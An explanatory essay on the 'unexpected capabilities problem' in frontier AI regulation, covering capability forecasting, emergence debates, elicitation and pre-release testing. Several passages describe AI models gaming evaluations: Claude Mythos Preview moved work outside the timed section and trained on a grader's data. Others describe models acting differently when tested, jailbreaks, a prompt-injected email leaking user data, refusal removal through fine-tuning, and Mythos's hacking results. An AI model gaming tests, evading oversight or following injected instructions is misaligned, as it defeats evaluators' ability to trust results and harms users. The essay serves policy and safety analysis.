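# The Unexpected Capabilities Problem in Frontier AI Regulation

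## The argument of the 2023 paper

The unexpected capabilities problem is the claim that dangerous capabilities can arise in AI models unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after deployment. The name comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper published that July by Markus Anderljung, head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and 23 co-authors. The paper claims that capabilities are hard to predict and hard to detect, and concludes from this that governments should ensure that developers test the most powerful models before releasing them, and should perhaps require a licence too.

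Several of the authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the proposals would regulate. Others came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Some wrote and edited, while others gave feedback or took part in a workshop on a draft. According to a note on the first page, neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorse every claim. In a short summary also titled *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager conceded that industry co-authors raise a natural worry about bias and called that suspicion healthy.

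### What counts as frontier AI

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text, are a familiar example. Developers usually train them on a simple objective, such as predicting the next token (a word or part of a word), and a model's loss is its error on that objective. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in FLOP. Deployment means making the model available, whether through a chatbot, through an interface that other companies' software can call, or by publishing the model for anyone to download. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do.

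Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. They gave four examples of such capabilities: enabling a non-expert to design and make a new biological or chemical weapon, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception.

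The word "could" in the definition is deliberate. To the authors, no model then on the market appeared to have capabilities that severe. But many of the precautions they wanted, such as risk assessments, have to happen before anyone knows what a model can do, so a definition limited to models with proven dangers would apply too late. They thought regulators should assume that the next generation of models might qualify, and suggested using very large training compute as a first way to identify candidates.

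The definition leaves out narrow systems, even lethal ones. Researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including some known chemical weapons. The authors thought more targeted laws should cover such tools, since whoever builds one intends the harm or can at least foresee it. They treated foundation models differently because a developer could produce something dangerous without meaning to or knowing it.

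The authors admitted that their definition is awkward to apply. To decide whether a model falls under the rules, a regulator must first judge how likely it is to have dangerous capabilities, which they considered very difficult. Some of the 24 authors preferred to define frontier development as any attempt to push general capabilities beyond what already exists.

### An older worry

The idea predates the 2023 paper. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) included a section on "emergent hazardous capabilities" in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda for machine learning. They pointed out that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 became able to do arithmetic as its developers made it larger, although nobody had explicitly trained it to. They also described an image generator whose users found, after its release, that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to a request made the pictures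 markedly better. They concluded from cases like these that developers will struggle to deploy models safely without knowing what the models can do.

Their remedy was mostly research. They wanted large research groups to start scanning models for capabilities that nobody had yet observed, and to have tools to predict sudden jumps in capability. They warned against relying solely on regulation, since competition and lobbying can weaken it. The 2023 paper adopted much of their diagnosis and treated the problem as one for government to address.

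Schuett (2023) wrote in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that new capabilities "can emerge unpredictably" as models grow. A later, retitled version of that article added the phrase "unexpected capabilities problem" and cited the white paper for it. Schuett was also one of the white paper's 24 authors.

### The premises

The core of the argument takes up only a few pages. Put as premises, it runs like this:

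1. A model's overall performance improves smoothly as developers add compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), but specific capabilities can improve suddenly.
2. A foundation model might be good at so many tasks that nobody can test them all.
3. People keep finding ways to raise a model's capabilities after its release.
4. A model may behave differently in testing and in use.

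The conclusion is that regulation which does not require sufficient testing before deployment may fail to keep dangerous models from the public.

Overall performance, measured by loss, improves smoothly, so a developer can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text. That forecast does not identify which skills the model will gain. Anderljung and colleagues cited sudden gains in modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, while noting that other researchers dispute whether such jumps are real. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Anderljung gave the usual intuition for why they might happen. A model learning to add long numbers guesses at first. It may learn that two four-digit numbers add up to a number of four or five digits, but this helps very little. To get sums right, it has to do the arithmetic,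 so accuracy stays poor until training produces a mechanism that does this, and then rises sharply.

*Frontier AI Regulation* argues briefly that exhaustive testing is impossible. Testers can only look for abilities that somebody has thought of. The paper notes that developers have learned a good deal about the limits of their models by releasing them to users in stages. It quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that some abilities come to light only once a million people have the model. A dangerous ability could therefore go undiscovered until many people already have access to it.

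The authors gave the most detail for the premise that a model's capabilities can grow after release, listing five techniques. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on data for one task. Chain-of-thought prompting has the model work through a problem step by step. Tool use connects it to a calculator, a search engine or other software. Automated prompt engineering uses a language model to write and test prompts to find better ones. Foundation model programs build the model into a larger piece of software, and ready-made frameworks for doing this already existed. Tools and programs in particular can make the whole system more capable while the model itself hardly changes.

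Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, measured the effect of step-by-step prompting on a language model that OpenAI was already selling. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its reasoning, then fed that text back with a second prompt asking for the final answer. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems that take several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K, a harder set of maths problems. A large Google model improved by similar amounts. The added sentence brought no gain on two sets of commonsense questions. But a tester who asked the arithmetic questions without it would have underestimated what the same model could do.

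The last premise has the least support in the paper. Anderljung and colleagues noted that machine learning researchers already knew of models behaving differently in testing and deployment, and they presented the dangerous version, in which harmful behaviour first appears in public use, as a long-run possibility. Hendrycks and colleagues had offered the analogies of simulated digital organisms that evolved to "play dead" while being monitored and of Volkswagen, which built cars to get around emissions monitors.

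These premises support the conclusion that rules may fail without adequate testing, but they do not show that testing is enough. If nobody can test a model on every task, and new techniques keep arriving, a model can pass every test and still surprise people later. This is why the authors' proposals continue to apply after a model's release.

### Three meanings of "unexpected"

The word covers three different situations, and the paper moves between them rather freely.

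A capability may be unpredicted, meaning that nobody forecast it before training. The paper's examples are the sudden gains in arithmetic and Farsi. A capability may also be undetected, meaning that the model has it at release but the tests miss it. The paper's example is the string "solidgoldmagikarp", which made GPT-3 malfunction and was discovered years after the model's first deployment. Or a capability may be unlocked later by a technique or tool that people discover or add after release, as with step-by-step prompting.

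The line between undetected and unlocked capabilities is not perfectly sharp, since in a sense the arithmetic ability was in the model all along. A workable rule is to call a capability undetected if methods known at the time of testing would have revealed it, and unlocked if the necessary method was developed later.

Skills that nobody forecast are a reason to test every new model, and they need not cause harm if the tests find them in time. But testing has limits, because it can miss some skills and others may appear only with later software.

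The "solidgoldmagikarp" case is weaker than its place in the argument suggests. In February 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins reported tokens that triggered a "previously undocumented failure mode" in GPT-2 and GPT-3. Readers worked out the likely cause in the comments on the post, *solidgoldmagikarp plus prompt generation*. Some strings, including the names of Reddit users who had posted huge numbers of counting messages, had their own tokens but hardly appeared in the training text, so the models never learned a consistent way to handle them. One commenter added that the fault was mostly or entirely gone in later versions. This was a malfunction, not a capability, let alone a dangerous one. It does show that an oddity can go unnoticed for years in a widely used model.

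The paper's other examples of surprising capabilities are also harmless, such as doing sums, unscrambling words and solving maths problems. The argument extends to weapons design and hacking by inference, on the grounds that the same kind of training produces both sorts of skill. That is reasonable, but in 2023 the paper had no example of a severely dangerous capability that had surprised a developer.

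### Why a mistaken release is hard to undo

Anderljung and colleagues set the problem beside two others, and much of its force comes from the combination.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop a released model from causing harm. They find it hard to specify exactly what they want, and harder to make sure the model does it. Users get around safeguards by "jailbreaking", which means finding prompts that lead the model to do what its developer meant to prevent. Outsiders can also hide instructions in ordinary text, such as an email that looks harmless to a person but contains a command that makes an AI email assistant leak the person's data. And the same output is often fine in one setting and harmful in another. Anderljung told 80,000 Hours that a colleague got OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft a deceptive email aimed at a particular politician by claiming to be a cybersecurity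 researcher, for whom the request would have been legitimate.

The proliferation problem is that models spread. Training one of the most advanced models of the time cost tens of millions of dollars, but running it afterwards cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Some developers publish their models openly, and thieves may take others, even before release. Competitors commonly matched or beat a new result within one to two years, but models sometimes spread much faster. Meta gave approved researchers access to its language model LLaMA in February 2023, and within about a week users had posted the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on several websites.

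The three can combine. A company trains a model, adds safeguards against the dangers it knows of, and releases it. Months later somebody finds a dangerous capability that the safeguards were not designed for, and copies of the model may already be on computers the company doesn't control. As Anderljung put it in the interview, at that point "you can't walk it back". If the company runs the model only on its own servers, it can still restrict access or withdraw the model. For this reason the authors urged caution about publishing frontier models, though they regarded open release in general as an important public good.

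This was also why they thought rules for particular sectors would fall short. Many proposals at the time focused on where people use AI, such as in policing or safety-critical infrastructure. That works when a regulator can identify the risky users in advance. When a general-purpose model's dangerous capability is still unknown, nobody can say who those users will be, and the worst of them, such as criminals and hostile governments, are the least likely to obey. The authors concluded that regulation has to start with the developer and cover development, deployment and the period afterwards. CFG's series for policymakers keeps the same three-part division. It opens with *AI governance challenges part 1*, on unexpected capabilities, and its other two parts cover deployment safety and proliferation.

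### The remedies, from standards to licences

The mildest step the authors proposed was to develop safety standards with AI developers, independent experts, academics and consumer representatives, and they suggested four to begin with. Developers should assess each model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people can control it. Outside experts should also examine the model, with enough access, time and skill to draw out what it can do. (The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began such testing in November 2023, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.) The assessed risk should determine whether and how the developer deploys the model. After deployment, developers should watch for new information, for example by repeating a lighter assessment every three months, and should be able to withdraw a model quickly.

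These standards mainly address capabilities that tests might miss or that users might unlock later. For unpredicted capabilities, the authors proposed only experiments on small versions of a model before the full training run and a limit on how far each new model may go beyond the last one known to be safe. They acknowledged that a comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities did not yet exist.

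To link risk to deployment they sketched four levels.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk, even allowing for substantial later enhancement | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions and some high-school ones | Deploy with no extra restrictions from frontier AI rules |
| No severe risk found, but notable uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the weights from high-risk parties and monitor closely, for perhaps 12 months |
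| Some severe risks, but also safe uses | An assistant that helps create vaccines but, without safeguards, could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Deploy with strong safeguards, such as identity checks on users, limits on fine-tuning and bans on some applications |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pathogen capable of a COVID-level pandemic and order its manufacture | Do not deploy; protect the model from theft and consider deleting it |

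The row for uncertainty addresses the unexpected capabilities problem most directly. A clean test result there does not count as proof of safety, and the restrictions lift only after a period of use without clear evidence of severe risk.

A second, stronger measure would let regulators see how companies develop frontier AI. Companies could disclose information voluntarily or under a legal duty, regulators could audit them, and the law could protect employees who report dangers. The paper argues that self-regulation would probably be insufficient, and it also discusses a supervisory authority that could enforce the rules by publicly naming companies that break them, fining them or, in serious cases, barring them from the market.

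These penalties all come after the fact. Licensing, the strongest option, would require a company to get government permission before deploying a frontier model widely, and possibly before developing one. The authors compared a deployment licence to the approval of new drugs. They gave two main reasons for considering a development licence as well: someone can steal a model before its release, and companies often use models internally or test them on a small scale first, so a model may have large effects before its official deployment.

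They put strict conditions on licensing, however. It would be justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. Licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. Governments would first need usable standards, better evaluations and expert staff, and would have to keep the requirements up to date. In their summary, Anderljung and colleagues left open whether licensing was "both warranted and feasible right now". Speaking for himself to 80,000 Hours, Anderljung went further. He favoured licences for frontier developers and for each deployment, and probably for each new training run, but said that some of his co-authors were less certain.

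## Can a model's capabilities be predicted before training?

The claim that specific capabilities can improve suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly rests largely on one survey, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). In it, Wei, Tay and colleagues gathered dozens of tasks at which small language models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so, they wrote, nobody could predict it simply by extending the trend from the smaller models.

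Arithmetic is the best-known case. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, and then improved sharply. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³ FLOP to make the same jump. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 and two DeepMind model families, Gopher and Chinchilla, scored no better than chance with around 10²² FLOP of training compute but clearly above chance with 3 to 5 × 10²³.

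Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is perhaps the most telling example. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the model's design or training objective caused the failure, and suggested building a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and it beat chance even though it was broadly the same kind of model as GPT-3.

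A few months before that survey, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, described the contrast in general terms. It noted that loss falls so regularly with compute, data and model size that developers can plan their spending around it. But loss is an average over a huge range of text, and any one skill is such a small part of it that the skill can change quickly while the average barely moves. The paper compared this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a season.

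Their main example was again addition. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model was correct 8% of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. That last increase looks steep partly because the larger model has 13 times as many parameters and OpenAI had no GPT-3 model between those two sizes.

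### The mirage objection

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many of these jumps in ability come from how researchers score the answers.

The argument starts from the smooth fall in loss as models grow. Loss on a single token is the negative logarithm of the probability, *p*, that the model gives to the right token, so *p* rises smoothly as loss falls. If an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only when every token is right, the chance of a point is *p*¹⁰, assuming errors are independent.

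| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The middle column shows steady progress, while the last column starts near zero and then rises sharply, although both describe the same models. A small test makes the rise look even more sudden. On 100 questions, a model with a 0.1% chance of answering each one correctly will most likely get none right, so its ability looks absent when it is only very weak. The paper treats the formula as an approximation because errors in real models are not independent.

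They then tested the idea by giving GPT-3 models two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring, counting how many tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct each answer. Under this scoring, performance improved smoothly instead of jumping. When they went back to all-or-nothing scoring but used many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

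"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. These abilities appeared under only 4 of the 39 scoring methods in use, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for over 92% of them. For LaMDA, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far a model's stated probabilities are from the truth. The paper also produced apparent emergence deliberately. Networks that improved steadily at recognising handwritten characters seemed to gain the skill abruptly when they got credit only for getting several in a row right.

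Schaeffer made the claim more strongly in public than in the paper. He told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that "the mirage of emergent abilities only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." The paper says it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models, and it limits its conclusion to some of those that others had reported. Schaeffer and his co-authors also had no access to PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, so they could not re-score PaLM's answers on Word in Context.

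Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already falling in small models whose scores were still flat, but they could not tell from the falling loss at what model size the scores would rise.

### Sharp, predictable and predicted

Anderljung and colleagues replied to the mirage argument in an appendix. They wrote that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter, because people care whether a self-driving car crashes and whether a maths answer is right. Even if some smooth measure would predict the result, nobody may know beforehand which one. For example, a wrong answer to a maths problem could be scored by how close the number is or by how many steps were mistaken, and the two measures could give different forecasts.

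The point about crashes is true but doesn't settle much, because a sudden rise in an important score need not surprise anyone who has been tracking the right smooth measure, as the table above shows. The difficulty of choosing that measure is the better argument. It is easier to weigh if we ask separately whether a rise was sharp, whether someone could have forecast it, and whether anyone did.

GPT-3's arithmetic improved sharply with model size on one measure and gradually on another. Someone could probably have forecast the improvement, since the smaller models' mistakes were already shrinking. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo showed this afterwards, using the answers of finished models, and did not forecast the score of an untested model.

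The record of actual forecasts from those years is poor. GPT-3's developers misjudged what it would take to pass the Word in Context benchmark. Anderljung and colleagues noted that Gopher and Chinchilla beat forecasters' predictions for MMLU, and that GPT-4 did too, by a wide margin. For a regulator, this record matters more than the shape of the curve, because a government can't prepare for a capability using a forecast that could have been made but wasn't.

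OpenAI had already made one such forecast successfully. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published four months before *Frontier AI Regulation*, the company predicted GPT-4's pass rate on part of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models trained with up to 1,000 times less compute. It did so by finding a smooth measure that worked. For each problem, OpenAI took the negative logarithm of the pass rate, then averaged over the problems. This average fell along a simple curve as compute grew:

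average of −log(pass rate) = α × C⁻ᵏ

Here C is training compute, and α and k are numbers fitted to the smaller models. So the strong version of the 2023 claim, that nobody can forecast specific capabilities, was already false when the paper came out. But the forecast covered only part of a known test, and the report warned that performance on a single problem can get worse as models grow. Outsiders would also have needed OpenAI's smaller models to make the forecast.

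A range of 1,000 times is also unusually long. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested similar forecasts in hindsight on Pythia-12B, an open model trained with about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Forecasts of its pass rate were useful if they drew on models trained with at least about a hundredth of its compute. When they used only smaller models, the errors grew and the fitted parameters became unreliable.

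### Where forecasts break down

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the mirage explanation by comparing models by loss instead of size. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got roughly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and two versions of the GSM8K maths problems), scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

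This threshold remained under a smooth measure. On both exams, the probability that models gave to the right answer also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score improved earlier, but the authors argued that a better Brier score does not always mean a model has got better at the task.

Scores rise gradually once loss falls below the threshold. Forecasting is hard mainly because scores stay at chance above it, so a developer whose models all have a loss above 2.2 has no trend to extend. Du and colleagues found the threshold by training models past it. They did not forecast any unseen model's score, so their work does not show how accurate such a forecast would be. The 2.2 figure also comes from one set of training data and one way of dividing text into tokens, so another developer could not assume that it applies to their own models.

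Researchers disagree about whether capabilities emerge suddenly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length, changed abruptly at the same time in small models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still describes the suddenness of emergence as contested.

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found a reason why smooth measures may not be enough. They studied five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, where a model's answer depends on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the right answer from 10% to 20%, but raises that of one wrong answer from 5%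 to 25%. It now picks the wrong answer, even though it has become better at predicting the right one.

"Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?" measured how closely scores on individual questions followed training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation between compute and the log-probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. That share fell to about 40% when the right answer was compared only with the listed alternatives, and scoring answers as simply right or wrong weakened the link further. The Brier score did not restore it, although it had removed the sudden jumps in LaMDA's scores in "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?"

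The study examined correlations and did not forecast a larger model's performance, but it does support the appendix's reply. A smooth measure can still be a poor guide, and a forecaster also has to predict how the wrong answers will change.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that the approach often fails. In existing data from many tasks, performance closely followed a simple linear trend, after a suitable transformation, only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (August 2026) similarly concludes from the wider research that well-chosen measures reduce the irregularity but do not eliminate it.

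### Better forecasts over short distances

More recent work is more encouraging, within limits. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports on models with up to 17 billion parameters, trained at Apple and tested on twelve benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, maths and code. It fits benchmark scores directly to compute, whereas earlier studies usually forecast loss first and then converted it into a score. The curve is much like OpenAI's, with multiple-choice scores adjusted for guessing.

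The curve fitted to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP predicted the performance of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute with an average error of 2 percentage points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, while the two-step methods had average errors of more than 4.

This is a good result, but the researchers fitted the curve only to scores at least 5 points above chance. A skill therefore has to show up in smaller models before the method can forecast how it will grow. They also found that forecasts become reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs from task to task. Training data matters a great deal too, since scores on maths and code fell back to chance when the models were trained on ordinary web text without added material on those subjects. Their largest models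 used thousands of times less compute than the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a possible starting point for regulation.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, looked for signs of future performance in models that cannot yet do a task. They gave a model a worked solution by a human expert or a stronger AI model and recorded how well it predicted each next token. From these predictions they built 80 measures, such as how often the solution's next token was among the model's top five guesses. A model that fails at a problem may still assign high probability to the important steps when it is given the solution.

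They tested this on OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They used snapshots from roughly the first 6% of training to forecast the model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks at the end of training, about 18 times further on. The typical error (root mean square) was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for those from compute. Results varied by benchmark, and on one the compute forecast was almost exactly right while the new method missed by about 7 points.

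This is a forecast made during training. A developer can use it to see where a run is heading soon after it starts, which could be early enough to stop it, but it does not show that small models can be used to forecast the capabilities of a much larger one. Patel and colleagues said that the forecasts came from a single model and might not carry over to other sizes or designs.

### Dangerous skills, later training and tools

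None of these forecasts concerned a dangerous capability. They covered subjects such as school science, common sense, maths and short programs. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no rigorous method could reliably predict whether a planned model would have dangerous capabilities, and a method that forecasts scores on ordinary benchmarks does not do this. On a task as hard as designing a pathogen, small models would probably all fail. The Apple method would then have nothing to fit, and a developer would be on the flat part of Du and colleagues' curve without knowing where the flat part ends.

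Patel and colleagues suggested that specialists could write expert solutions for fields where current models are not yet competent, including drug discovery and protein design. Testers could in principle do the same for hazardous tasks and measure how well successive models predict the steps, though the paper did not try this. Someone would also have to identify the dangerous task first, so the method offers little protection against a skill that nobody has thought of.

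Another gap in the evidence is the effect of later training. Developers now often follow pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to pretraining and warned that later stages can change the scores. Patel and colleagues went somewhat further, using a version of OLMo-3-7B that had received extra training for reasoning. They predicted their measures at nearly twice the compute used in the snapshots they fitted, with an average error of about 4% of each measure's range. But they forecast only these measures, not test scores, and did not test agents, which are models that carry out tasks using tools.

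Small experiments can mislead developers about such improvements. Wei and colleagues collected evidence that fine-tuning models to follow instructions made them worse at 7 × 10²¹ FLOP of training compute or less and better at 10²³. (Another team soon got the technique to work in smaller models of a different design.) Step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only at around 10²³ FLOP. A developer who tried either technique on small models might reasonably have dropped it.

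The choice of prompt alone can make a forecast wrong. When Kojima and colleagues prompted OpenAI's model to reason step by step, it did far better on arithmetic questions than even a perfect forecast of its performance with plain prompts would have predicted.

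## Do tests find dangerous capabilities before release?

If nobody can reliably forecast a dangerous skill, developers have to look for it once the model exists. Capability evaluations are better at finding such a skill than at ruling it out. Breaking into a test network proves that a model can do it, but a model may fail either because it lacks the skill or because the testers chose a poor prompt, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too soon. A failure shows only that one attempt to draw out the model's best performance, known as elicitation, did not work. Test results therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do.

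A model's successes on tests also need some checking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model, when asked to make training code run faster, moved the work into a part of the program that wasn't timed. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader used and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such runs from the final scores.

### How hard the testers try

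Elicitation can make a large difference to test results. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6, its best model before Mythos, to speed up a piece of low-level code. The model achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard supporting software and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental version. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of human work and a 300-fold one with forty, so changing the software moved the model from below the eight-hour mark to well above the forty-hour mark.

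Money matters as well. The UK AI Security Institute, or AISI, found that a model's success rate on hacking tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens it uses per attempt:

success rate ≈ a + b × log₂(tokens)

Each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points, b, so the last few points on a hard task can be very expensive. When AISI raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on two simulated networks, performance improved by up to 59% and showed no sign of levelling off. An attacker would need money to do this, but no particular technical skill. In later tests that also covered software engineering, maths and healthcare, AISI found that fixed budgets can systematically understate what models can do, especially newer ones. A tester who keeps the same budget every year could therefore miss some of the models' progress.

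Models may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, which makes a poor result harder still to interpret.

### Improvements after release

Even a thorough test covers only the techniques that exist at the time. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much later techniques can improve a model. They express the improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need an estimated training compute of C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C.

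For example, researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It then beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, maths and dates. The fine-tuning therefore improved results on those tests as much as increasing the training compute more than 20 times would have, and it took about 0.1% of the compute of the original training.

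Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They cited an estimate of about $50 million for GPT-4's training compute, and 0.01% of that is $5,000. Some techniques made the model 100 times more expensive to run, which matters little to someone who needs only a few answers.

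These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also stressed that many of the gains are limited to certain tasks, whereas extra training compute helps with almost everything. They suggested a "safety buffer", with protective measures starting at a capability level below the one that seems dangerous.

Testers now routinely use many of the techniques on that list, which might have revealed a hidden skill in 2023. In its biology tests of Mythos, for example, Anthropic gave the model search and research tools and, in most evaluations, extra time to reason.

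OpenAI tried to estimate the worst-case risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, before releasing it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none of them. They also trained one version on biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and another on 264 hacking exercises.

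The biology training had a large effect. On one set of long questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline. Testing only the release version would have measured mainly its willingness to answer. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. It was also weaker than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and generally slightly stronger than the best open models from other companies. The hacking training had very little effect. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints.

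OpenAI rates a model's capability in biology as "High" if the model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and the company released gpt-oss.

This tests a model much harder than asking the finished product a list of questions, but it still gives only a lower bound on what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small and their supporting software simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous text that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also warned against judging each release only by how far it exceeds existing open models, since small increases can add up to dangerous capabilities.

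### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it did not plan to release to the public, largely because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic had not set out to create this severe capability, and the 2023 paper lacked a case of this kind.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for its cybersecurity skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy." *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the restricted release, likewise attributes them to the model's coding and reasoning. A month earlier, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only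 twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic made this task into a benchmark, Mythos succeeded 181 times.

That test left out some of the browser's normal defences, and nearly all the successes relied on the same two flaws. But Mythos still beat the earlier models after Anthropic removed those two flaws. It also found flaws in other software, including one that was 27 years old. After asking it to find serious flaws overnight, even Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had a complete working attack by morning.

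Early in training, Anthropic saw signs that the model would have very strong general capabilities. It reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use an early version widely from 24 February. The security findings that Carlini and colleagues published on 7 April came mostly from the preceding month, so much of this testing seems to have happened after internal use began. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers had worried most about the model's ability to turn separate flaws into complete attacks. Anthropic restricted access, giving it to large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their software first, and noted that its own safety policy did not require this restriction.

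AISI tested Mythos independently before deployment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos also completed a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the takeover would take a person about 20 hours. On average, Mythos completed 22 steps and Opus 4.6 completed 16. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one.

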